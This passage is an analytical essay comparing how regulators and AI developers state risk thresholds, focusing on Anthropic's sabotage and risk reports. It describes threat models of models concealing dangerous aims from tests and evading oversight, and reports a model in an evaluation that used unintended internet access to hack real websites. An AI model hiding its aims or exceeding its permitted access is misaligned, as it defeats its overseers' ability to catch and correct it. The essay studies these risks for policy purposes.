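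Road vehicles have a vaguer standard. Since 1966, American law has aimed to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents. UN and EU rules for automated driving use similar words and take a competent and careful human driver as the baseline. The EU rules for fully automated vehicles also suggest a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, which the European Commission based on accident data for cars, buses and lorries. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that doing so leaves no unreasonable risk.

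The regulator has chosen a careful driver as the baseline for everybody. That is close to the comparison needed by someone who would otherwise drive, but it is the wrong one for someone who would otherwise take a bus, because bus passengers are much less likely to die per mile than people in cars. A shuttle could meet the standard and still be more dangerous for her than the bus.

### Safe because of the benefit, or whatever the benefit

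American law gives "safe" quite different meanings for a heart pump and a food dye, though the FDA judges both.

Under FDA regulations, a medical device has a reasonable assurance of safety when valid scientific evidence shows that the probable health benefits of its intended use "outweigh any probable risks." This standard is the closest in the table to practical safety because it compares B with pD for a stated use. It permits very large risks when the benefit is larger. In the main trial of a modern implanted heart pump, about one patient in ten had a stroke within two years. The FDA approved the pump because most of these patients had little chance of surviving long without a pump.

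The regulation requires a device's benefits to exceed its risks, but doesn't require the device to be better than the next best treatment. A patient choosing between two approved pumps therefore can't learn from their approval which is better, or how large the risks are. She would be badly wrong to read "safe" as "unlikely to hurt me".

For food additives, the FDA defines safety as a reasonable certainty "in the minds of competent scientists" that the substance is not harmful as people will use it. This standard doesn't consider benefits, so an additive that makes food cheaper must be as safe as one that only changes its color. This is defensible because people who eat the additive often don't know it is there and could usually do without it. B in the threshold is therefore small, and the standard treats it as zero.

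Congress went further for cancer. The Delaney Clause of 1958, which it extended to colour additives in 1960, forbids the FDA to find an additive safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. In the 1980s the FDA tried to make an exception for tiny risks, such as that of Orange No. 17, a cosmetic dye whose lifetime cancer risk it estimated at one in 19 billion at most. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risk was trivial but held that the law allowed no exception. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding the risk was worth about a twentieth of a cent per person over a lifetime, so almost any reason to prefer the dye would have outweighed it.

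Under the clause, the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food in January 2025 because the dye causes cancer in male rats, while stating that the mechanism does not occur in humans. A regulator who defends standards in words can point out that this statute set a numerical limit on risk, of zero. By the 1980s the FDA had better evidence than Congress had in 1958, but it had no power to act on it.

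### The duty to reduce risk further

Under practical safety, a risk needs no further scrutiny once it is too small to affect the decision to use something. British law requires scrutiny even of risks that small. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the resulting level of risk is usually called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

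The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes largely from a mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed, and the employer argued that it could not afford to prop every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer had to make this comparison for the road in question, which might have needed props even if others did not.

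Suppose a safety measure costs C and reduces by Δp the probability of a harm that costs D. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the measure when C is less than ΔpD. The British test requires it unless C is greater than kΔpD, where k is greater than one. The courts and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, have never set a value for k. The factor k works like the multiplier m in Adler's discussion of imposed risks.

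Suppose the shuttles provide two million rides a year, each worth $10 to the passenger, and the probability of a fatal crash equals the operator's upper bound of one in a hundred million per ride. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, against benefits of $20 million. A better sensor would halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $100,000 a year. The operator must fit the sensor if it costs $60,000 a year. If it costs $250,000 a year, the operator must still fit it when k is three, but not when k is two. The sensor lowers the cost of the risk to each passenger from ten cents a ride to five, and no passenger who values the ride at $10 would change her mind about boarding over five cents. An operator that failed to fit a required sensor would therefore be breaking the law even though the shuttle was practically safe without it.

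The test of practical safety is whether a risk is too small to affect a stated decision. The duty to reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) extends that test from the decision to use the technology to every decision about improving it. A risk may be too small to affect whether anyone should ride but large enough to affect whether the operator should buy a sensor that would reduce it. The risk is ALARP when it no longer justifies any available measure.

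HSE fits this duty into a wider scheme with three regions of risk: unacceptable, tolerable only if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended it to all the industries HSE covered and put figures on the boundaries. A yearly risk of death is unacceptable above about one in 1,000 for workers and above about one in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. Below about one in a million, it is broadly acceptable.

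| Yearly risk of death | HSE's treatment | Expected cost per person at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 (workers) or 1 in 10,000 (public) | Unacceptable, save in exceptional circumstances | Above $10,000 or $1,000 |
| From there down to 1 in a million | Tolerable only if ALARP | Down to $10 |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable; HSE does not usually press for more | Below $10 |

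A risk can be tolerable without being practically safe. A worker near the top of the middle band faces an expected loss of almost $10,000 a year, which is enough to make many people look for another job. A risk in the lowest band is practically safe for most purposes, but even there the employer must take every reasonably practicable measure to reduce it.

These figures do not bind anybody. Brightmine's *R2P2*, a trade-press account, explains that the document contains the criteria HSE uses for its own decisions and does not tell employers what to do. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, says that industry still relies on the document widely, but often wrongly. It is easy to mistake the top of the tolerable band for a target and stop there. An employer who reduces a worker's risk from one in 900 to one in 1,100 has left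 the unacceptable region but has not shown that the remaining risk is ALARP.

HSE also regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. This is the only criterion among the older standards that states both a frequency and a number of deaths. But "50 or more" has no upper limit. An accident that killed 50 people once in 5,000 years would cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, and one that killed 5,000 at the same frequency would cause one a year. The criterion sets the same limit for both, so treating the second more severely depends on the inspectors' judgement.

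American nuclear regulators are trying to drop a similar duty. For about 50 years the NRC has required licensees to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. In July 2026 it proposed removing the ALARA requirement but keeping the limits, with stricter precautions as doses approach them. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. A driver couldn't tell whether that meant 50, 45 or 25, and Nieh thinks reactor designers are in the same position.

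He has a point about the uncertainty. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist quoted in the same report, thinks ALARA was a fair idea that in practice pushed companies into ever stricter measures, because people disagree about what is reasonable. But regulators could reduce the disagreement without dropping the duty. For its own cost-benefit work, the NRC already values each person-rem, one rem received by one person, at about $5,200, which is a $9 million value of life multiplied by a cancer risk of 5.8 in 10,000 per rem. At that value, a shield that would spare a plant's workers ten person-rem in total is worth buying if it costs less than about $52,000. With a figure of this kind in the rule, designers could calculate what ALARA required of them.

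The proposal is also awkward because the NRC kept the linear model, on which every extra dose adds some risk. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that President Trump had ordered the agency to consider fixed doses below which radiation would count as safe, and that the agency found no scientific support for them. Under the linear model, a worker who receives the full yearly limit of 5 rem takes on a lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about one in 350. Someone who received that dose every year would be well inside HSE's unacceptable region for workers. A limit that high is tolerable mainly because hardly any workers get near it, which is partly due to ALARA.

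The NRC and the industry expect doses to stay low anyway, mainly because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation safety practice* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, fears that without the rule companies will lose an incentive to maintain the practices that protect people. Workers' dose records should eventually show who was right. But a standard set out in words and guidance can change without changing the public claim, so in the meantime an operator could let average doses double and still truthfully tell workers that the plant complies with all federal dose limits.

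### What the laws on AI require

The EU's AI Act uses the terms of the older standards. Article 9 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control medical equipment. It requires risk management measures to ensure that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). Who makes that judgement isn't specified, but the provider must run the risk management process and so judges first. For many systems, no outside body checks the provider's judgement before sale, though national authorities can intervene afterwards.

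The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but sets no figure for either. It requires risk to be reduced through design "as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, because a measure can be technically feasible but prohibitively expensive. Another paragraph refers to an "appropriate balance" in applying the measures, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk through ALARP and proportionality. That interpretation would make the duty workable, but courts have not yet ruled on it.

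Another provision may narrow which residual risks count. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. A provider might therefore argue that the article does not cover a serious risk that no reasonable measure could reduce, even though a buyer would want to know about that risk more than any other.

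None of this is in force yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

General-purpose models come under different articles, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. They may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, such as a table that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

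A developer that signs the code then sets its own criteria for accepting the risk. These are normally measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The developer must add a safety margin to allow for uncertainties such as tests that miss some of the model's capabilities, later improvements in the model, and users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable with this margin, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced and reassessed the risk. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

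The code's instructions for making a safety claim cover many of the items in the shuttle's table, including the evidence, the uncertainty and the conditions of use. Its weakness is the threshold, because when a tier is defined by capability, a developer can tell the AI Office that its model is below the tier without saying how likely the model is to harm anyone. The code also doesn't prescribe the size of the margin. Two developers could sign it and accept risks that differ by a factor of 100, and the public would see only that both had judged their models acceptable.

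California and New York require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closely modelled on it. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban.

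| Law or code | Status in October 2026 | Who judges | Probability | Size of harm | Must a developer withhold a model with unacceptable risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider, subject to national authorities | To be assessed; no figure | To be assessed; no figure | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developer, reporting to the AI Office | Estimate required, in numbers or words | Estimate required, in numbers or words | Yes, if it has signed |
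| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins in January 2027 | Developer | No figure | As in California | No |

The figures in the last two rows are lower thresholds for damage, not upper bounds. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The definition has no upper limit, so it covers an incident that would kill 51 people and one that would kill five million, but not one that would kill 40 and destroy little property.

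Suppose a developer announced that the probability of a catastrophic incident, as California defines it, was at most one in 100,000 a year. If the incident killed 51 people, the expected loss would be about 0.0005 deaths a year. If it killed five million, the expected loss would be 50 deaths a year. The announcement is consistent with both, so it would not be enough for anyone to decide whether to accept the risk. American law caps the compensation the nuclear industry must pay for an accident at roughly $16 billion. The damage itself could be larger, and the victims or the taxpayer would have to bear the rest.

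SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This rule should discourage outright deception. It could also discourage precision, because the state's attorney general can test a published probability against later events much more easily than a claim that the risk is acceptable.

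## The case for graded words backed by a written argument

European aviation regulators could work out a limit of one in a billion per flight hour because airlines had already flown many millions of hours and had accidents to count. The developer of a new AI model has no such record. Older models are a poor guide to a more capable one, and the disasters people fear most, such as a terrorist using a model to start a pandemic, have not happened. Most frontier developers therefore describe the danger in graded words, such as "very low" risk or "High" capability, and publish at least part of their reasoning. They can argue that this is more honest than a number, because readers would take a figure like one in 40,000 for a measurement, whereas a phrase published with its reasons lets them see how much of the judgement is guesswork.

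The reasons for a risk rating matter more than its wording. Telling a councillor only that the shuttle's risk is "very low" informs her little more than telling her it is "safe". If the operator adds that the rating rests on brake tests in dry weather and a year of trouble-free operation with the current software, she knows to ask how the brakes perform in rain, and whether the rating still holds after the next software update.

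### Reasons to avoid a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimated probabilities of human extinction caused by AI. They say a probability can come from past cases, as when an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers; from a good enough understanding of the mechanism, as with the roll of a fair die; or from judgement. In their view, extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no adequate theory, so any estimate rests on judgement alone.

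The insurer can estimate risk from counts because she has a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the new one. Suppose developers have released 200 models and none has contributed to a catastrophe. If all 200 are comparable to the next model, the upper bound on the chance that a release contributes to a catastrophe is about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. If only the latest five are capable enough to be comparable, the bound is about 45%. The thirtyfold difference comes entirely from the choice of which models count as comparable, and that choice can't be made from the release record alone.

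Judgements about rare events are also hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a probability of one in 1,000, and another gives each of them one in 100,000. Even if the first forecaster is right, there is a 90% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the two forecasters' records will look equally good.

This argument is strongest for forecasts of extinction over several decades. A developer rating one model for the next six months has an easier task, because its staff can test what the model can do now. They still have to turn the test results into a probability of harm, and they can easily produce a number that means less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, includes an example. The researchers believed that their training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking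 power, but they had no precise definition of "narrow". So they had an earlier model score each task from 0 to 100 for this danger. Apart from a few tasks where the scoring failed, none scored above 18. Anthropic openly presents this as an attempt to quantify an intuition, but the scores aren't probabilities, and a reader can't tell whether an 18 should worry her.

Numerical estimates can also drift towards a target, even when nobody lies. When Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles, including Challenger, over the programme's 135 flights. Suppose a developer estimates a risk by multiplying five probabilities, each of which honest experts could put three times higher or lower. If the developer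 picks the low end every time, the product falls by a factor of 243, which would turn one in 5,000 into less than one in a million.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung looked for a way to use numerical risk estimates without relying on them too heavily. A risk threshold might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung find risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release.

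This is a sensible compromise, but only if a company states how much risk it would accept before it chooses its capability thresholds. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

The case against numbers also faces the objection that "very low" is itself a claim about probability. If nobody has grounds for a number, it isn't obvious that anybody has grounds for the words. The best reply is that people can often rank two risks without knowing the size of either. A doctor can be sure that one operation is more dangerous than another without a good estimate for either. But the ranking alone doesn't tell a patient whether to have the operation. To decide that, she needs to know roughly how large the risk is, so the word has to convey its size.

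The argument from false precision counts against writing "0.0025%", but not against writing "between one in 1,000 and one in a million", because a range that wide makes the large uncertainty clear. A developer who can't defend even that range has little basis for saying "very low".

### What the written argument looks like

A safety case usually breaks its main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four types. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, at some later stage, that AI advisers with a good record judge it safe.

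Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 combines the first three types. Its subject is sabotage, which means that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. An example would be a model that distorts the results of safety research. The main worry is a model that pursues dangerous aims consistently and conceals them. Anthropic makes three claims to show that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be such a model:

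- A model trained by the company's current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have such aims in the first place.
- Tests, monitoring and some study of the model's internal workings found no evidence of them.
- Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding them from tests of this kind.

Anthropic doesn't think that any one of these is enough alone. Together they have the form of a standard calculation in probability. Let q be the chance that a newly trained model has dangerous aims, and h the chance that a model with such aims would get through the tests unnoticed. If harmless models always pass, the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is

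qh / (qh + 1 − q).

With invented values of one in 20 for q and one in ten for h, the answer is about one in 190. If h is one in two, the answer is one in 39. If dangerous models always pass the tests, the answer is one in 20, the same as q, so passing is no evidence of safety.

Both inputs to "one in 190" were made up, and Anthropic has no records from which to estimate either, so somebody who prefers words would rightly call the figure worthless. But the formula does show that the tests are less reassuring the larger h is, so the third claim deserves more scrutiny than the number of tests the model passed.

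The written argument also includes its own limits. Anthropic admits that its case is weaker for a model that adopts dangerous aims only in certain situations, so it adds a fourth claim, that Opus 4.6 is too limited in its hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm while security measures and monitoring are in place. Anthropic also says it cannot reuse the argument for every future model, because the argument depends on experience with a similar, slightly older model that gave no warning signs. If a developer published only "one in 190", readers would not learn that the figure might not apply to the next model.

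### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published enough ratings for outsiders to see how the wording has changed over time. The first appeared in October 2025 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models (roughly, actions that go against what the developers intended) would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The full version of the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) has "not completely negligible" instead of "not fully negligible". The report on Opus 4.6 used "very low but not negligible".

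Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers the whole company and four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Kind of risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

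The summary gives no probability for any of these ratings. Just below them, Anthropic concludes that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", although it rated three of the four "very low". So "low" is both one grade on the scale and a loose term for the grades near the bottom. The rating for automated research omits the words "but not negligible", and it's unclear whether this means that the risk is negligible. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) had announced that such reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

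The size of the harm is equally unspecified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework under which the company publishes these reports, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses the numerical definitions in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. The policy's list of required contents for a risk report includes an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but not a scale that defines the ratings.

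In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. This is more informative than "very low" alone because readers learn which way the risk is moving. It also shows that a risk can rise noticeably and still be graded very low.

One correction shows how little distinguishes undefined risk grades on the page. Anthropic (2026) had described the alignment risk for two configurations of its next model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. On 25 June it changed the summary to "very low". A misprinted number is just as easy to overlook, but an engineer with two conflicting risk figures for a shuttle's brakes could recalculate the risk from the fault records and find out which was right. A reader with two conflicting, undefined grades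 can only ask the author which one was intended.

Seven weeks later, in its company-wide report of 14 August, Anthropic raised its official rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and senior people in the company had argued for both ratings. In September, Anthropic repeated the new rating for Claude Fable 5.1 and again attributed it to increased uncertainty.

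If the arguments still support "very low" and Anthropic published "low" to allow for doubts about them, then the August rating works like an upper bound, while the earlier ratings may have been best estimates. In that case, the estimated danger may not have changed, only the allowance for error. Readers can't tell from a single word whether the best estimate or the upper bound changed. Anthropic could have shown this with numbers, for example by keeping a best estimate of one in 100,000 and raising its upper bound from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

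The August report also revised an earlier rating. For eleven months up to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The February report did not cover the platforms. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low.

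A numerical estimate in February would have missed the same gap, since the analysts would have left the same platforms out of the calculation. The published reasoning was more useful than either a word or a number because, once the company knew about the missing filters, anyone who had read the February report could see which part of it had been wrong. Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about, which is a good reason to raise a rating even when nobody has been hurt.

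### Multiplying words

The August report treats risk as expected harm and splits it into parts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the main claims one at a time. Anthropic separates misalignment that it already has reason to think exists from misalignment that it doesn't know about. It then divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would show up across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is

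probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Anthropic then fills in the factors with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, probably | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

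One remaining part of the total is harm that comes about in some way other than the eight Anthropic analysed, which include a model copying itself to outside computers and planting flaws in code. The other is misalignment that a person or another AI system put there on purpose.

Splitting the argument into factors makes it much easier to criticise, because readers can say exactly which factor they doubt. For instance, thezvi accepts that pervasive misalignment is unlikely, but does not accept that safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain it. He argues that Anthropic would already have missed the misalignment in all its tests, so there is little reason to expect the company to catch it afterwards. He also doubts that a problem is less dangerous if it appears only in narrow circumstances, since those might be the ones in which a model has detected that it is not being tested.

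Combining the factors into a total is harder, because people can't multiply words. Suppose pervasive misalignment would kill a million people if nothing stopped it. One reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a one in 100 chance that it occurs, and "somewhat likely" to mean a two in three chance that it is stopped. Her expected loss is 1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/3, or about 3,300 deaths. Another reader takes the same words to mean one in 10,000 and nine in ten, and gets 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or ten deaths. Both readings are reasonable, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than 300 because of only two ratings. Both readers also had to supply the number of deaths themselves, because Anthropic gives no rating for it.

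Graded words are also hard to add up. A total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so, as thezvi notes, the total must be at least "low". It is hard to see how the arguments as a whole could then support "very low". Perhaps Anthropic meant only naturally arising misalignment, or perhaps the two grades overlap. If the company had used even rough numbers, its staff would have had to decide what the ratings covered and whether they overlapped.

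The factors also depend on one another, so multiplying them as though they were independent would be a mistake, as it would be with the three safety valves that one fire could disable. The report's most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If this claim is false, the absence of bad signs is much less reassuring, and Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would also fail.

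This dependence can greatly affect the result. In the first reader's figures, the probability that pervasive misalignment causes harm is 1/100 × 1/3, or one in 300. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models do have strong covert capabilities, and that in this case pervasive misalignment has a probability of one in five and no safeguard works. That adds 0.05 × 0.2, or one in 100, which is three times the original figure. Most of the risk would then come from the possibility that a premise of the argument is wrong. On this view, Anthropic was right to raise its rating because of uncertainty, even though it still believed each of its claims.

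One incident gives some evidence of how much Anthropic would notice. thezvi points out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found this out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. A model that is trying to hide should be harder to catch than an accident in a test.

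### What outside reviewers can do

A written argument is only useful if somebody competent tries to find fault with it, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, shortly after contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

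METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. It agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it considered some of the supporting subclaims weak. One explanation is that the subclaims back each other up, so the conclusion can hold without some of them. Another is that "very low" covers such a wide range that the risk still falls within it when the argument is weakened. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance that a dangerous model gets through the tests from one in ten to one in two made the result about five times worse. A company would have had to revise a published number after that change, but it could have kept the term "very low".

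METR was more critical of the company-wide report in May 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. People who work with a model every day are well placed to judge whether it could replace a colleague, and they may have been right that it couldn't. But the rating was about the probability of a catastrophe, and a survey about the model's skill covers only the first step towards one.

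METR's finding shows that publishing reasons gives outsiders something to test. If Anthropic had published only the words "very low", or only a figure of one in a million, METR would have had nothing to review. The finding doesn't show that the risk was higher than Anthropic thought, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. By September, Anthropic was rating the risk from automated research as "low" and reported that METR's tests of its newest model were consistent with this.

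Outside review is still largely optional. Anthropic commits to a full external review when a report has important passages blacked out and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, which it did not do for the August report. Anthropic did give Mythos 5 the draft and access to internal messages and documents, and it published the model's criticism, which described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not revise the report to address them. The exercise was worth doing, but a model whose trustworthiness is in question can't replace an independent reviewer.

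The policy states that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment. It calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't follow, and says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether its argument is strong enough.

### Which decision changes with the rating

A grade is most useful when readers know which decision depends on it. With Anthropic's grades, that is hard to tell. Under its policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report and any plans that follow from it. If Anthropic judged the risk across the industry to be high, and justified going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it would have to publish extra analysis and get approval from its board and the trust. The rules for risk reports specify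 no consequence if a grade changes from "very low" to "low".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that when Anthropic raised its rating, it had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model slightly stronger than Mythos 5, but was not slowing development more broadly. The higher rating may not be why Anthropic held the model back. thezvi suggests that Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, but also that it might be specialised for the company's own work.

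In February, Anthropic said that its activities passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low. That conclusion depends on how low the risks were. The forms of sabotage that Anthropic prioritizes include those that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill a billion people has a one in 100 chance of happening, and successful sabotage would add another one in 200. If the chance of successful sabotage is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 5,000 deaths, or $50 billion at $10 million a life. If it is one in ten million, the expected loss is half a death, or $5 million. Many people would call both probabilities very low, but a benefit worth $1 billion would justify only the smaller risk.

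Other developers tie their words more closely to decisions, though they often use the words for something else. The frameworks four of them published in 2025 show the differences.

| Developer | Grades | What they describe | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, Critical | The model's capability | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
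| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" | The model's capability | A safety case before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Moderate, High, Critical | How far the model would help someone cause a catastrophe | Moderate: release. High: hold back. Critical: stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on tests | The model's answers | Release only if scores are within the limits |

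OpenAI's "High" describes what a model could do without safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains with them in place, so the same model could receive both grades. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also graded the remaining risk and allowed a model's release only if that risk was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Readers get a rough size for the harm, but no grade or probability for the remaining risk.

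Google DeepMind relies mainly on the written argument. When a model reaches one of the company's critical levels, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The safety case must show that the risk has been reduced to a manageable level, and the company decides what is manageable. Of the four, Meta's framework links grades to decisions most clearly, because each grade comes with an instruction. Its weak point is the boundary between the top grades. A model is "Critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack depends on what other tools attackers could get, so the same model could drop a grade when a competitor releases something similar.

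xAI's framework is the exception in using numbers, and it illustrates why the other developers are wary of them. xAI set a limit of fewer than one answer in 20 to dangerous requests that the model should refuse. This is easy to check, and it settles a decision. But someone who tries 20 different wordings, each with a one-in-20 chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The limit gives no indication of whether the answer would help to hurt anybody. The company also required its models to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure, and few readers would connect that figure with any particular level of danger.

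When a decision depends on a grade, the developer has a motive to change what the grade means. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapon, saying that the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would need. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold. The Next Web reports that the company said in August that they may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

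The new wording may be better, since replacing a rare expert is closer to what would make such an attack possible. Still, thezvi expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed one. He thinks recent decisions have been good, but he would prefer companies to keep to thresholds they set in advance, even when doing so hurts them. A developer can move a numerical threshold too, as some regulators have, but the public can then see how far it has moved. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much more risk "functionally substitute" allows than "significantly help" did.

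## The case for stating a probability bound and a damage bound

Anthropic described its threshold only in words, but in 1999 physicists published numbers to reassure the public about a new particle collider. A colleague outside the review used a simple multiplication to show that these numbers were much less reassuring than the physicists thought.

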